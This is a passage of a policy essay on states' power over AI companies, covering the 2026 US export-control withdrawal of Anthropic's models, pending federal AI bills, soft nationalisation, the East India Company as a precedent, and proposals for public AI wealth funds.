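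Short-term gains on tests may also overstate what pupils learn. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, found that AI tutors can improve learning, depending on how the teaching is structured and how engaged the learner is. But there is much less evidence on whether pupils remember the material later or can apply it to other problems. Schools also look after children while their parents work, and bring them together with other children. If parents lost their jobs to AI, they would need the childcare less, and home schooling would become easier.

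Public schools can buy the same AI tutoring software, so cheap tutoring does not by itself give private schools an advantage. Busemeyer and Iversen assume in their model that public and private services are equally good. If public schools adopted AI tutors slowly, better-off families would have an additional reason to leave. A government might therefore want to automate its services quickly to keep those families, even if this added slightly to the deficit, as it does in Bastani and colleagues' model.

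### Medicine, security and arbitration

Medicine is harder to replace with software. AI can interpret a patient's symptoms at home, but a patient with appendicitis still needs a surgeon and an operating theatre. Health systems also spread the cost of illness across the healthy and the sick, and AI could undermine this by making illness easier to predict.

Suppose 90 of 100 people each need $1,000 of care a year and the other ten each need $31,000. If everyone shares the cost, each pays $4,000. An insurer that could identify the 90 healthy people might cover them for $1,500 each. If they left the shared system and stopped contributing, the remaining ten would have to pay $31,000 each. Governments can prevent this by requiring everyone to contribute or by forbidding insurers to choose customers by health. Busemeyer and Iversen attribute the growth of private insurance since the 1980s partly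 to better information about individual risks.

For policing and courts, there are more predictions than evidence. *AI and Leviathan* (2023), an essay by Samuel Hammond for the Foundation for American Innovation, imagines neighbourhoods that buy their own drones and share facial recognition cameras that alert residents when a known burglar appears. Lawsuits written with AI's help would overwhelm the courts, while private AI arbitrators would read all the evidence in a dispute and decide it in an afternoon. Private companies would inspect food and workplaces through automated monitoring, leaving public inspectors with less and less to do. The essay predicts all this if the American government hardly changes, and expects countries with more capable civil services to adapt.

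Like today's private guards and arbitrators, these substitutes would still rely on public police and courts. Arbitration also works only between parties that have agreed to it, so it can't replace courts in cases such as burglary. Most countries have joined the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty under which their courts enforce arbitration awards from abroad. Faster AI arbitrators could take many cases away from public judges, but they could also make public courts more important for enforcing awards.

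Private provision may still weaken support for public services. Residents who pay for their own patrols might vote for a smaller police force, and if burglars moved to poorer neighbourhoods, those neighbourhoods would need more police just as funding fell. Private organisations can also exclude people and impose rules that a government could not. The Foundation for American Innovation essay compares this to the airport searches and strict homeowners' association rules that people already accept. It argues that the arrangement is tolerable because people can leave, but that protects only those who can afford to move.

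### How ride-hailing replaced taxi regulators

Ride-hailing is the Foundation for American Innovation essay's main example of private companies taking over a public body's work. Cities once controlled taxis by licensing drivers and setting fares, partly because a passenger who hailed a stranger's car could not judge the driver or negotiate a fair price. Uber and Lyft address both problems with apps that show the price in advance, track each journey and let passengers rate drivers, and the companies can remove drivers with low ratings. According to the essay, taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90 per cent to 10 per cent in five years.

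Passengers left taxis one at a time, without having to vote for the change or wait for the city to reform its taxi rules. As taxis lost customers, the regulator lost much of its influence. AI could have a similar effect wherever a public body exists mainly because customers cannot judge quality for themselves. For example, an AI system that reliably checked builders' work or restaurants' kitchens could make an official licence less valuable.

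But the platforms did not escape regulation for long. In 2018 New York City limited the number of ride-hailing vehicles and approved minimum pay for their drivers. Passengers' ratings had taken over some of the regulator's work, such as discouraging rude drivers, but they did nothing about congestion or low pay. Those problems affect people other than the passenger, so no passenger could solve them by choosing a different app. The companies also needed public roads, and the city could decide who could use them commercially.

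### Privately run towns

The essay predicts that many cities will eventually become company towns that pay for security and other services out of land rents. Two existing places come close to this in different ways.

Próspera is a private development on the Honduran island of Roatán. A 2013 law let investors create zones with their own taxes, regulations and ways of settling civil disputes. Próspera offers businesses low taxes and private arbitration, though Honduran criminal law still applies there. Honduras's Congress repealed the law in 2022, and its Supreme Court ruled it unconstitutional in 2024. The company behind Próspera responded to the repeal with a claim for nearly $11 billion under a trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. The company thus relied on Honduran law for its powers and on a treaty between states when those powers were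 threatened.

Starbase, in southern Texas, is the town around SpaceX's rocket launch site. In May 2025 its voters, most of them SpaceX employees or people with other ties to the company, voted 212 to 6 to make it a city, and a SpaceX executive became mayor. As a city, Starbase can levy property tax and control land use, but these powers come from Texas law, and the Texas legislature can change them. The city still relies on state courts, and SpaceX needs federal licences to launch its rockets and earns much of its income from government contracts. The company gained control of a local government without becoming independent of the state or federal government.

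## Whether governments can still compel AI companies

The argument from force assumes that a state can make AI companies obey it. In 2026 the US government tried to do so several times. It forced one leading company to withdraw its best models and persuaded another to hold back a release. But it relied on laws Congress had written for other purposes, and its own security agencies wanted the technology it was restricting.

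### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

By early 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were running on US government systems, including classified ones. The company accepted lawful national-security work except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon objected to these exceptions. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the real disagreement was over who should set the limits. Anthropic wanted its models to follow the company's values, while the armed forces could argue that no supplier should have a veto over lawful uses.

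The Defense Department then tried to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that can shut a company out of military contracts. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this attempt legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in June. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI signed its own contract to supply AI for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic. The Pentagon could expel one supplier because another was ready to replace it, but it had not made Anthropic accept its terms.

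### From a voluntary order to a forced withdrawal

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said could do some cybersecurity tasks better than people. The company offered it only to selected technology firms and to organisations that maintain critical software. The White House drafted an executive order on such models, withdrew it in late May, and issued a slightly milder version on 2 June.

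Trump's executive order on AI invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. CFR's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* explains that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, runs a classified process for deciding which models the order covers. The order says that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, regretted that the order created the framework for a workable system but left it voluntary. Just Security argued that the administration had no choice, because the courts would quickly stop a compulsory system that no statute authorised.

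Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department found a statute it could use and sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos it had released to the public. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

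The government did not publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology as well as goods. Under these rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to apply for an export licence immediately, without the usual public consultation. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

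These rules most clearly cover a model's weights, the billions of numbers that anyone with enough computing power can use to run a copy. But people who use Fable over the internet never receive its weights. Export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of American software, so the House of Representatives passed a bill in January that would extend them to such use. Harvard Law Review also calls the regulations a strained fit, and notes that the Trump administration had itself rescinded a rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

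The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other companies' public models shared. The government allowed both models to return on 1 July.

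By then OpenAI had changed its own plans. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it was doing this at the government's request and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. No published order required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen the government shut down a rival's products.

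### Whether this amounts to licensing

In October, an article in the legal publication Lawfare described these arrangements as a de facto licensing system. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not released its framework for reviewing models. Outsiders therefore did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether companies could still share their models with foreign governments.

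The Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank where Conner works, makes the case at greater length. It accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The Cairo Review cites reports that some AI executives now believe the government expects early access and continuous consultation before major launches.

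"Licensing" describes OpenAI's experience better than Anthropic's. OpenAI waited for approval before a broad release, but Anthropic's Fable was already on sale, so the order to withdraw it was more like a product recall. Both cases differ from ordinary licensing, where applicants can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "arbitrary" and suggests that the government may have been punishing Anthropic for the military dispute. According to Rozenshtein, officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which fits that explanation but does not prove it.

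The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects mainly to the secrecy. The president could, for example, give his own party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other party, and nobody outside would know. The events of June are therefore good evidence that a powerful state can still make AI companies obey, but not that voters or legislators control how it uses that power.

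### The bills before Congress

Congress could replace these improvised powers with a law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills that were under discussion in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
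|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Schiff | Trahan |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control on release | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal standards, but the government can block dangerous models |

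The MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. The centre could also require a specified level of human oversight, which in practice would let it ban fully automated AI research. The act would also make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions.

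Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but criticise its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Act is also still a discussion draft, and it is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Congress has been slow to act on AI. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed through committee and none had reached the House floor.

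### Between regulation and nationalisation

A government can control an AI company without owning it. Cheng and Katzke, who study AI governance, use the term "soft nationalization" for a gradual increase in government control through many separate measures. These range from ordinary safety rules to vetting customers, rationing computing power, restricting what staff may publish, and directing a company's daily operations. Cheng and Katzke expect the US government to add these measures as its security concerns grow, and to fully take over companies only as a last resort.

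They give several reasons why full nationalisation is unlikely. The largest companies are worth more than $1 trillion each, their AI research is closely tied to the rest of their business, and American politicians generally prefer private competition. Critics reply that these obstacles would matter much less to a government that was frightened enough. That seems right for an emergency, since governments have taken over large companies in wars and financial crises. But it also supports the idea that control would grow in steps, because officials rarely become that frightened all at once.

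The Cairo Review expects a similar escalation. Governments first require companies to report to them, as the Biden administration did in 2023 under the Defense Production Act. They then require permission for some releases and uses, and the last stage brings classified projects and government priority over companies' chips and power. According to the Review, the United States began requiring permission in June 2026 without passing a law to authorise it.

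Some governments are also taking or discussing shares in technology companies. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) counts this as an early form of nationalisation. But shares matter more for income than for control, since the US government stopped the sale of Fable without owning any of Anthropic.

China has less need to seize companies because it already has more ways to direct them. It can review their security, require them to register models, allocate computing power, and steer them through state-owned partners. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that an outright takeover could drive away the researchers and slow the experiments that make Chinese AI companies useful to the government. A government may be unable to make a company's staff build a better model even if it can force the company to hand over its current one.

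### How states and companies strengthen each other

In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) sort the relationship between states and companies into four types, according to which side acts and whether it strengthens or weakens the other. They argue that it is too simple to assume, as accounts of a contest between the two often do, that one side's gain is the other's loss.

| | Strengthens the other side | Weakens the other side |
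|---|---|---|
| A state acts on companies | Subsidies, research grants, priority access to chips and energy | Fines, antitrust cases, export controls, cutting off electricity |
| A company acts on a state | Surveillance tools, weapons, faster public services | Moving abroad, lobbying, keeping its models' workings secret |

Singh and Reuel illustrate each type with a case. The US government strengthened AI companies by removing safety rules and backing Stargate, a private plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres. The European Union constrained them with laws on digital services and AI that carry large fines. The Chinese company DeepSeek censors its models' answers on politically sensitive subjects, and China's government has built DeepSeek's technology into surveillance systems. Their example of a company that weakened a state is Meta, whose platforms Russia used to interfere in the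 2016 US election. This is the weakest of the four cases because Russia intended the harm, while Meta supplied the means.

The framework helps explain why the events of 2026 look contradictory. The government restricted Anthropic's models while its agencies used them, and the same pressure that hurt Anthropic gave OpenAI an opening at the Pentagon. However, the framework does not measure power, so it cannot show whether states are gaining or losing it overall. Singh and Reuel also acknowledge that it leaves out later reactions. For example, a surveillance system may strengthen a government when it is installed but leave it dependent on the supplier ten years later.

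### Governments' reliance on a few suppliers

The US government already depends on private AI for some of its most sensitive work. Reports in early June suggested that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. If those reports are right, the department was trying to exclude Anthropic as a supplier while one of its own agencies wanted to keep using the company's best model.

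The government also seems to have depended on a company to tell it when to act. Amazon, which reportedly warned officials about Fable, is a major investor in Anthropic and rents it computing power. The Cairo Review suggests that the few large cloud companies could become unofficial regulators, since they host the models and can see problems early. A government that relied on them could legally stop a model but would need their help to know which one to stop. Cloud companies also sell their own AI or invest in companies that do, so they could gain or lose from what they report.

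Using the power can also harm the state. An order that bars foreigners from a model can exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it. Rozenshtein adds that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry, which gave officials a reason to settle quickly. The harm would be greater if ministries relied on one company's models for their daily work, since shutting down a model would also disrupt that work.

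For now, the US government has several suppliers to choose from, which limits how much any one of them can demand. Losing Claude was inconvenient for the Pentagon but did not leave it without AI. Its position would be much worse if one company gained a long lead, or if all the leading companies refused the same use. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, which would address a different weakness by giving officials their own knowledge of the models.

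### Moving abroad, publishing models and lobbying

A company that dislikes a government's rules can threaten to leave. Singh and Reuel give the example of Singapore, where the technology industry contributed 17.7 per cent of GDP in 2024, so even an implied threat might discourage strict regulation. The leading American companies would find it harder to leave the United States. Their staff, data centres and largest customers are mostly there, and they would have to move their models' weights abroad, which is the kind of transfer that export law covers most clearly and that the government could most easily forbid.

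Governments have a harder time controlling models whose weights anyone can download. Developers cannot recall such a model after release, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Export controls can then work only at other points, such as chips, which large users still need in large numbers. American courts may be another obstacle. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow way to regulate these models.

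Tighter control of American companies could also send customers elsewhere. Foreign businesses lost access to Fable overnight because of a dispute in Washington, and some may prefer a Chinese model they can run on their own computers. The US government could therefore gain power over its companies while those companies lose share of the world's AI use.

Lobbying may be a more effective defence for companies than leaving. In an essay published days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block models that outside assessments found unacceptably risky, and asked for protection against political favouritism. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to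 Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop.

A company that has just lost its main products to an unexplained order has good reason to want the government's powers to be narrow and well defined. Narrow powers would also suit any company that wanted less regulation, so it is unclear from the draft which motive mattered more. Two stronger bills, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, still appeared within seven weeks of its release. Companies have had more success blocking federal rules than escaping orders the government has already issued.

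### The East India Company

Britain once had to bring under control a company far more independent than today's AI companies. Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. By the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India, collected taxes there and had an army of around 200,000 men, most of them Indian. Singh and Reuel cite the company as an example of a private body that acquired the powers of a state. Parliament took those powers away in stages.

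| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent the company £1.4 million, created a governor-general for its Indian territories, and required it to show ministers its official correspondence |
| 1784 | Set up a Board of Control in London to direct its political and military affairs |
| 1813 | Ended its monopoly of trade with India, except for tea |
| 1833 | Ended its trading business and left it to govern India on the Crown's behalf |
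| 1853 | Took away the directors' power to choose its civil servants, who now had to pass an examination |
| 1858 | Transferred its territories and army to the Crown, after a rebellion that began among its Indian soldiers |

Parliament got its first opportunity in 1772, when the company was close to bankruptcy and asked the government for a loan, to which ministers attached conditions. It got further chances because the trade monopoly in the company's charter lasted only for a fixed term, usually 20 years, and the company had to bargain for each renewal. By 1813, merchants in other British ports were campaigning against the monopoly because they wanted to trade with India themselves.

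Parliament also had power over the company because its directors, shareholders and headquarters were in London, under English law. The company had its own army in India, but it relied on the Royal Navy to protect its ships and on regular British troops in its larger wars. Parliament made the change easier for shareholders to accept by guaranteeing them a dividend of 10.5 per cent a year after 1833, paid from Indian taxes.

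Even with these advantages, the process took 85 years. The company had friends and shareholders in Parliament, and in 1783 it helped defeat a bill that would have put it under government commissioners. The king also opposed the bill, and he then dismissed the ministry that had proposed it. Orders took months to reach India, and governors sometimes began wars before London could object. Parliament also left the company in charge of Indian administration long after it stopped trading, partly because the government had no other organisation ready to do the work. Control by Parliament gave Indians no say in how Britain ruled them.

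AI companies are weaker than the East India Company was in several ways. They have no armies or territory, and their data centres need electricity, permits and police protection. Government orders also reach them much faster. The order of June 2026 took effect within hours, whereas a letter from London to Calcutta took months.

But AI companies do not need to renew a charter, because a modern corporation can exist indefinitely, and the leading AI companies have raised their money from investors, not from the Treasury. A licensing law could partly recreate the old bargaining power. If every new model needed approval, as it would under the proposed MONITOR Act, a company would have to return to the government every few months instead of every 20 years. That would work only while the company needed to release new models to stay in business.

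The transfer of the East India Company's army to the British government in 1858 is a less reassuring precedent. The soldiers could take orders from a new employer, but many of the European troops protested that nobody had asked for their consent, and the government had to let around 10,000 of them leave. A government that took over an AI company would need people who could make its models follow the new owner's instructions, and most of those people would be the company's own engineers.

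## Public ownership and other arrangements made in advance

Parliament won its concessions from the East India Company when the company needed a loan or a new charter. AI companies also need things from governments. In 2026, politicians with very different views, as well as some of the companies, proposed giving the public a share of the industry while it is still growing.

### The case for acting early

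A government can get no more from a firm than its cooperation is worth to that firm. If permits, electricity and protection are worth 10 a year to an AI company, it will accept any deal that costs it less than 10. If the company later generates its own power, guards its own sites and makes most of its own equipment, the same cooperation might be worth only 2, and the company would refuse any deal that costs more.

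The US government has already charged companies for its cooperation. AMD and Nvidia, which make chips, agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales in China in return for export licences, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* (2026). In August 2025 the government also converted grants it had promised Intel into 9.9 per cent of the company's shares, when Intel badly needed the money.

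Governments also have a reason to act before AI companies list on the stock market, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed to do. Before a listing, a government can negotiate with a few founders and large investors. Afterwards, pension funds and ordinary savers will own some of the shares too, and they would resist a law that reduced their value.

This argument for settling early assumes that governments' bargaining position will weaken. If Borretti is right that a state could seize automated companies without losing much, a government could demand more after automation than before it, and the companies would have more reason to settle early. Nobody knows which will happen. If a government's cooperation is equally likely to be worth 2 or 18 later, its average value is the same as a certain 10. But the low outcome would probably come just as revenue from wage taxes was disappearing, so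 a cautious government should prefer to settle early.

Settling these arrangements early is risky because nobody yet knows which companies will succeed. A one-time stake in today's leading companies would not cover a company founded in 2030.

### How either side could break the deal

An early deal helps a government only if the company keeps to it. Suppose the government's cooperation is worth 10 to a company in the first year, 6 in the second and 2 in the third. If the company has agreed to pay 5 a year, it gains by stopping before the third payment, and the government collects 10 instead of 15. Payments of 8, 5 and 2 also add up to 15, but the company never pays more in a year than the cooperation is worth to it. A government that expects companies to need it less over time should therefore collect most of the payment early.

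The company has the opposite worry, that the government will demand more once the data centre is built. Suppose the centre costs $50 billion to build and will earn $60 billion, but its chips and equipment would fetch only $15 billion if sold. Before construction, the government can ask for at most $10 billion. Afterwards, it could demand up to $45 billion before the company would prefer to close the site. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, and oil companies experienced it when governments rewrote their contracts in the 1970s. A company that expects such treatment will build elsewhere or insist on guarantees.

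AI could weaken either the government's position or the company's. If the company builds more data centres, the government has more to threaten, but the company also needs less help from the government as robots and private power supplies improve.

Giving the government shares is an extreme form of early payment, because the company hands them over once and doesn't have to keep a promise every year. But shares don't guarantee an income. A company can reinvest its profits and pay no dividends, or move its best models into a new firm in which the government has no stake. Courts can stop some of this, but a company strong enough to ignore them could disregard the government's rights as a shareholder as easily as it could refuse to pay taxes.

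A deal is more likely to last if each side keeps something the other needs. A government could grant permits for limited terms or connect a data centre to the grid in stages, so that the company continues to need its approval. The company could ask for protection under a treaty, like the one Próspera's investors used against Honduras. A deal is also more likely to last if many voters benefit from it and would notice if it ended.

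### The ownership proposals of 2026

The most ambitious proposal came from Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The shares would go into a public wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund whose returns pay for services or are paid out to citizens. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate their AI operations, and the bill has rules to stop companies moving abroad to avoid the tax.

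Sanders wants the fund to provide control as well as money. A seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions it thought would hurt the public, such as those that might cause widespread job losses. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

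Roll Call judged in June that a Republican Congress was unlikely to pass the bill. It has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Sanders would then have to introduce it again to revive it.

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April, in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The fund would invest in AI developers and companies that use AI, and could pay the returns to households, according to Deutscher's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026). Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* supports the idea, arguing that ownership has to spread because wealth will increasingly go to whoever owns the machines.

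In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted every leading American developer to do the same. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that none of the others had said it would take part, and that a person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary. A deal would probably need an act of Congress, whereas the Intel deal relied on an existing law about chip subsidies. By early December no agreement had become public. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders told NPR that he had discussed his own plan with Altman, who "was not enthusiastic".

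President Trump likes the general idea, and said in June that a public stake would make Americans partners in the AI boom and "would be a beautiful thing", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). People in the industry were then discussing stakes of 1 to 5 per cent. Trump has talked about voluntary stakes, not a tax, and has not announced their size or which companies would take part. In 2025, he ordered the Treasury and Commerce departments to plan a national wealth fund, which he suggested might buy TikTok.

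Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts more weight on taxes. He argued in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, much of the workforce would need long-term income support. His suggestions for funding it, quoted in Roll Call, include taxes on the relevant companies and a higher capital gains tax. He also mentions universal capital accounts, in which every citizen would own investments.

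The company's economic framework ties these measures to the unemployment rate. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes three levels. At around 5 per cent, every newborn would get a capital account. At around 10 per cent, the government would expand unemployment insurance and help with basic needs. AI wealth funds would be introduced only at the third level, when unemployment passes its historic highs. American unemployment reached 14.8 per cent in April 2020 and about 25 per cent in 1933, so the third level would begin only in a deep crisis.

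Waiting until automation has displaced many workers avoids taking shares from companies whose technology never has that effect. But if governments lose bargaining power as automation spreads, they would be asking for the shares when they were least able to get them. Congress could avoid this by passing a law now that would take effect automatically if unemployment reached a given level.

### What a stake would pay

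Sanders's office valued a half stake in the leading AI companies at $7 trillion in June, so the companies would be worth about $14 trillion in total. The table shows what different stakes would pay if a fund distributed 4 per cent of its value each year among about 342 million US residents.

| Stake | Value of the fund | Yearly payout | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, at its March valuation | $42.6 billion | $1.7 billion | $5 |
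| 5% of all leading AI companies | $700 billion | $28 billion | $82 |
| 50% of all leading AI companies | $7 trillion | $280 billion | $819 |

Sanders's own estimate is a little over $1,000 a person because his bill allows a 5 per cent payout. Even $280 billion is less than a tenth of what the federal government collected in the seven months to April 2026. To pay every resident $15,000 a year, a 50 per cent stake would have to be worth 18 times as much, or a 5 per cent stake 183 times as much.

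The $14 trillion is a rough figure. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in its March funding round, about 6 per cent of the total. Sanders's office gave no breakdown of the rest in its announcement, but much of it is presumably the AI business of large groups such as Google and Meta, which has no market price of its own. Valuations of specialist AI companies have been rising. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic might soon be worth trillions of dollars, and in October Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, expected multi-trillion-dollar listings. A total of $20 trillion would raise the $82 in the table to $117.

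The payout rate is more doubtful than the valuation. Under Sanders's bill the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Many AI companies don't make a profit, and large American technology companies usually pay annual dividends worth less than 1 per cent of their market value. At 0.5 per cent, the $7 trillion fund would pay about $100 a person a year. The commission could use its votes to demand larger dividends, but the companies would then have less to spend on research and data centres.

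Sanders's office also states that AI companies, not the government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. The government would not lose any money it had spent, because it would have paid nothing for the shares. But as owner of half of each company, it would bear half the fall in value, and any programme that relied on the dividends would have to shrink.

A government could buy the shares instead. If it borrowed $700 billion at 4 per cent to buy a 5 per cent stake, the interest would be $28 billion a year, the same as the payout in the table, so it would gain only if the shares rose. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, reports that economists on both left and right have made a similar objection to a US wealth fund, which is that the government already runs a deficit and would have to go further into debt to invest.

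Korinek and Lockwood are more favourable because they see a public stake as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but people keep their jobs and go on paying income tax. If AI replaces most workers, the shares should rise in value just as wage tax revenue collapses. A stake bought with tax revenue also doesn't discourage investment the way a tax on the normal return does. They treat wealth funds as preparation for the loss of wage taxes and a supplement to consumption taxes, so they don't suggest that a fund could pay for the state by itself.

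They do not, however, support a levy like Sanders's. In their model, an unexpected one-time tax on existing capital would do less harm than a permanent tax on the returns, because people cannot undo investments they have already made. But they consider it impractical. Investors would see that the government could do it again, and Sanders's tax would not be a surprise even the first time. An investor who thought there was a 30 per cent chance of another 50 per cent levy would expect to lose 15 per cent of any new investment.

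### Alaska and Norway

Sanders and Altman both compare their plans to funds that invest oil income. Alaska set up its Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution, and has paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident since 1982. Norway's fund, created in 1990, now holds well over $2 trillion and is the largest owner of European shares.

| | Alaska | Norway | Sanders's proposed fund |
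|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | Royalties, mostly from oil on state land | Taxes on oil companies and the state's own oil holdings | Half the shares of leading AI companies |
| Value per person | About $110,000 | More than $390,000 | About $20,500 |
| Investments | Worldwide | Worldwide, except Norway | American AI companies |
| Who gets the payout | Residents and the state budget | The state budget | Residents and public programmes |

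Both governments turned something they already owned into more varied investments. The AI companies belong to private shareholders, and Cameron considers them too different from oil for the same model to work. Sanders answers that AI was built on "the collective knowledge of humanity", so the public has a claim to it. That is a moral argument for sharing the profits, but a court would still ask whether Congress can take half of a company without paying for it.

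Norway invests abroad so that its income no longer depends on oil, whereas Sanders's proposed fund would have to keep its AI shares however risky they became. Keeping them makes sense if the aim is to insure against the loss of wages to AI, but less sense if the fund has to provide a steady income.

Alaska's dividend also shows that popularity can keep a deal going for forty years without fixing how much it pays. The constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's Supreme Court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to it. The fund has since become the largest source of money for the state's general budget, so the dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025, competes with schools and police for funding every year.

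Alaska has no state income tax, but Alaskans still pay federal income tax. Alaska's fund, like Norway's, therefore doesn't show what happens when investment income replaces most taxes on work.

### A government that regulates its own investment

A government that owns shares in an AI company has a financial reason to let the company release a model that should be delayed. It may also be reluctant to let the company fail. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, thinks this combination of control and self-interest is likely to lead to disaster. Sanders's bill would ban the fund from bailing out AI companies, but a later Congress could rescue them with other money.

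A small public stake would add little to the government's existing conflict of interest, while Sanders's plan would increase it greatly. The federal government already takes 21 cents of each dollar of taxable profit through corporate income tax. A 5 per cent stake would entitle it to 5 per cent of the remaining 79 cents, raising its interest to about 25 cents. A 50 per cent stake would raise it to about 60 cents. However, a shareholding is more visible than a tax and favours particular companies. If voters received a dividend from five named companies, they might object to any rule that reduced it.

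Under the Sanders plan, the same commission would manage the fund and block harmful decisions. If the commission delayed a model and the fund's shares fell by a tenth, the fund would lose up to $700 billion. A regulator with no responsibility for the fund would have less reason to hesitate. Norway avoids most of this problem by banning its fund from buying shares in Norwegian companies, but the United States could hardly do the same, because most leading AI companies are American.

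Companies may also offer shares in return for protection. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the 5 per cent offer looked like a "political move" to gain favour. Zuckerman likewise suspects that a fund might mainly shield AI companies from regulation and competition. News of the offer came six days after OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But Altman first raised the idea with the administration in early 2025, so the events of June 2026 cannot have been his original motive.

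Companies that bargain with a government want something in return. A government can reasonably offer faster permits or help against thieves, but it should not offer leniency on safety, because the people who bear the risk have no part in the deal. The Intel deal is a poor guide to preventing such concessions. The government's shares are now worth about five times what it paid, but the administration negotiated the deal with almost no public debate, as Wilkins and Tucker (2026) point out in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*. They defend public ownership as a way to give people a say in how a few companies change their lives, and note that the administration has made similar deals with more than two dozen firms.

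### Who should hold the shares

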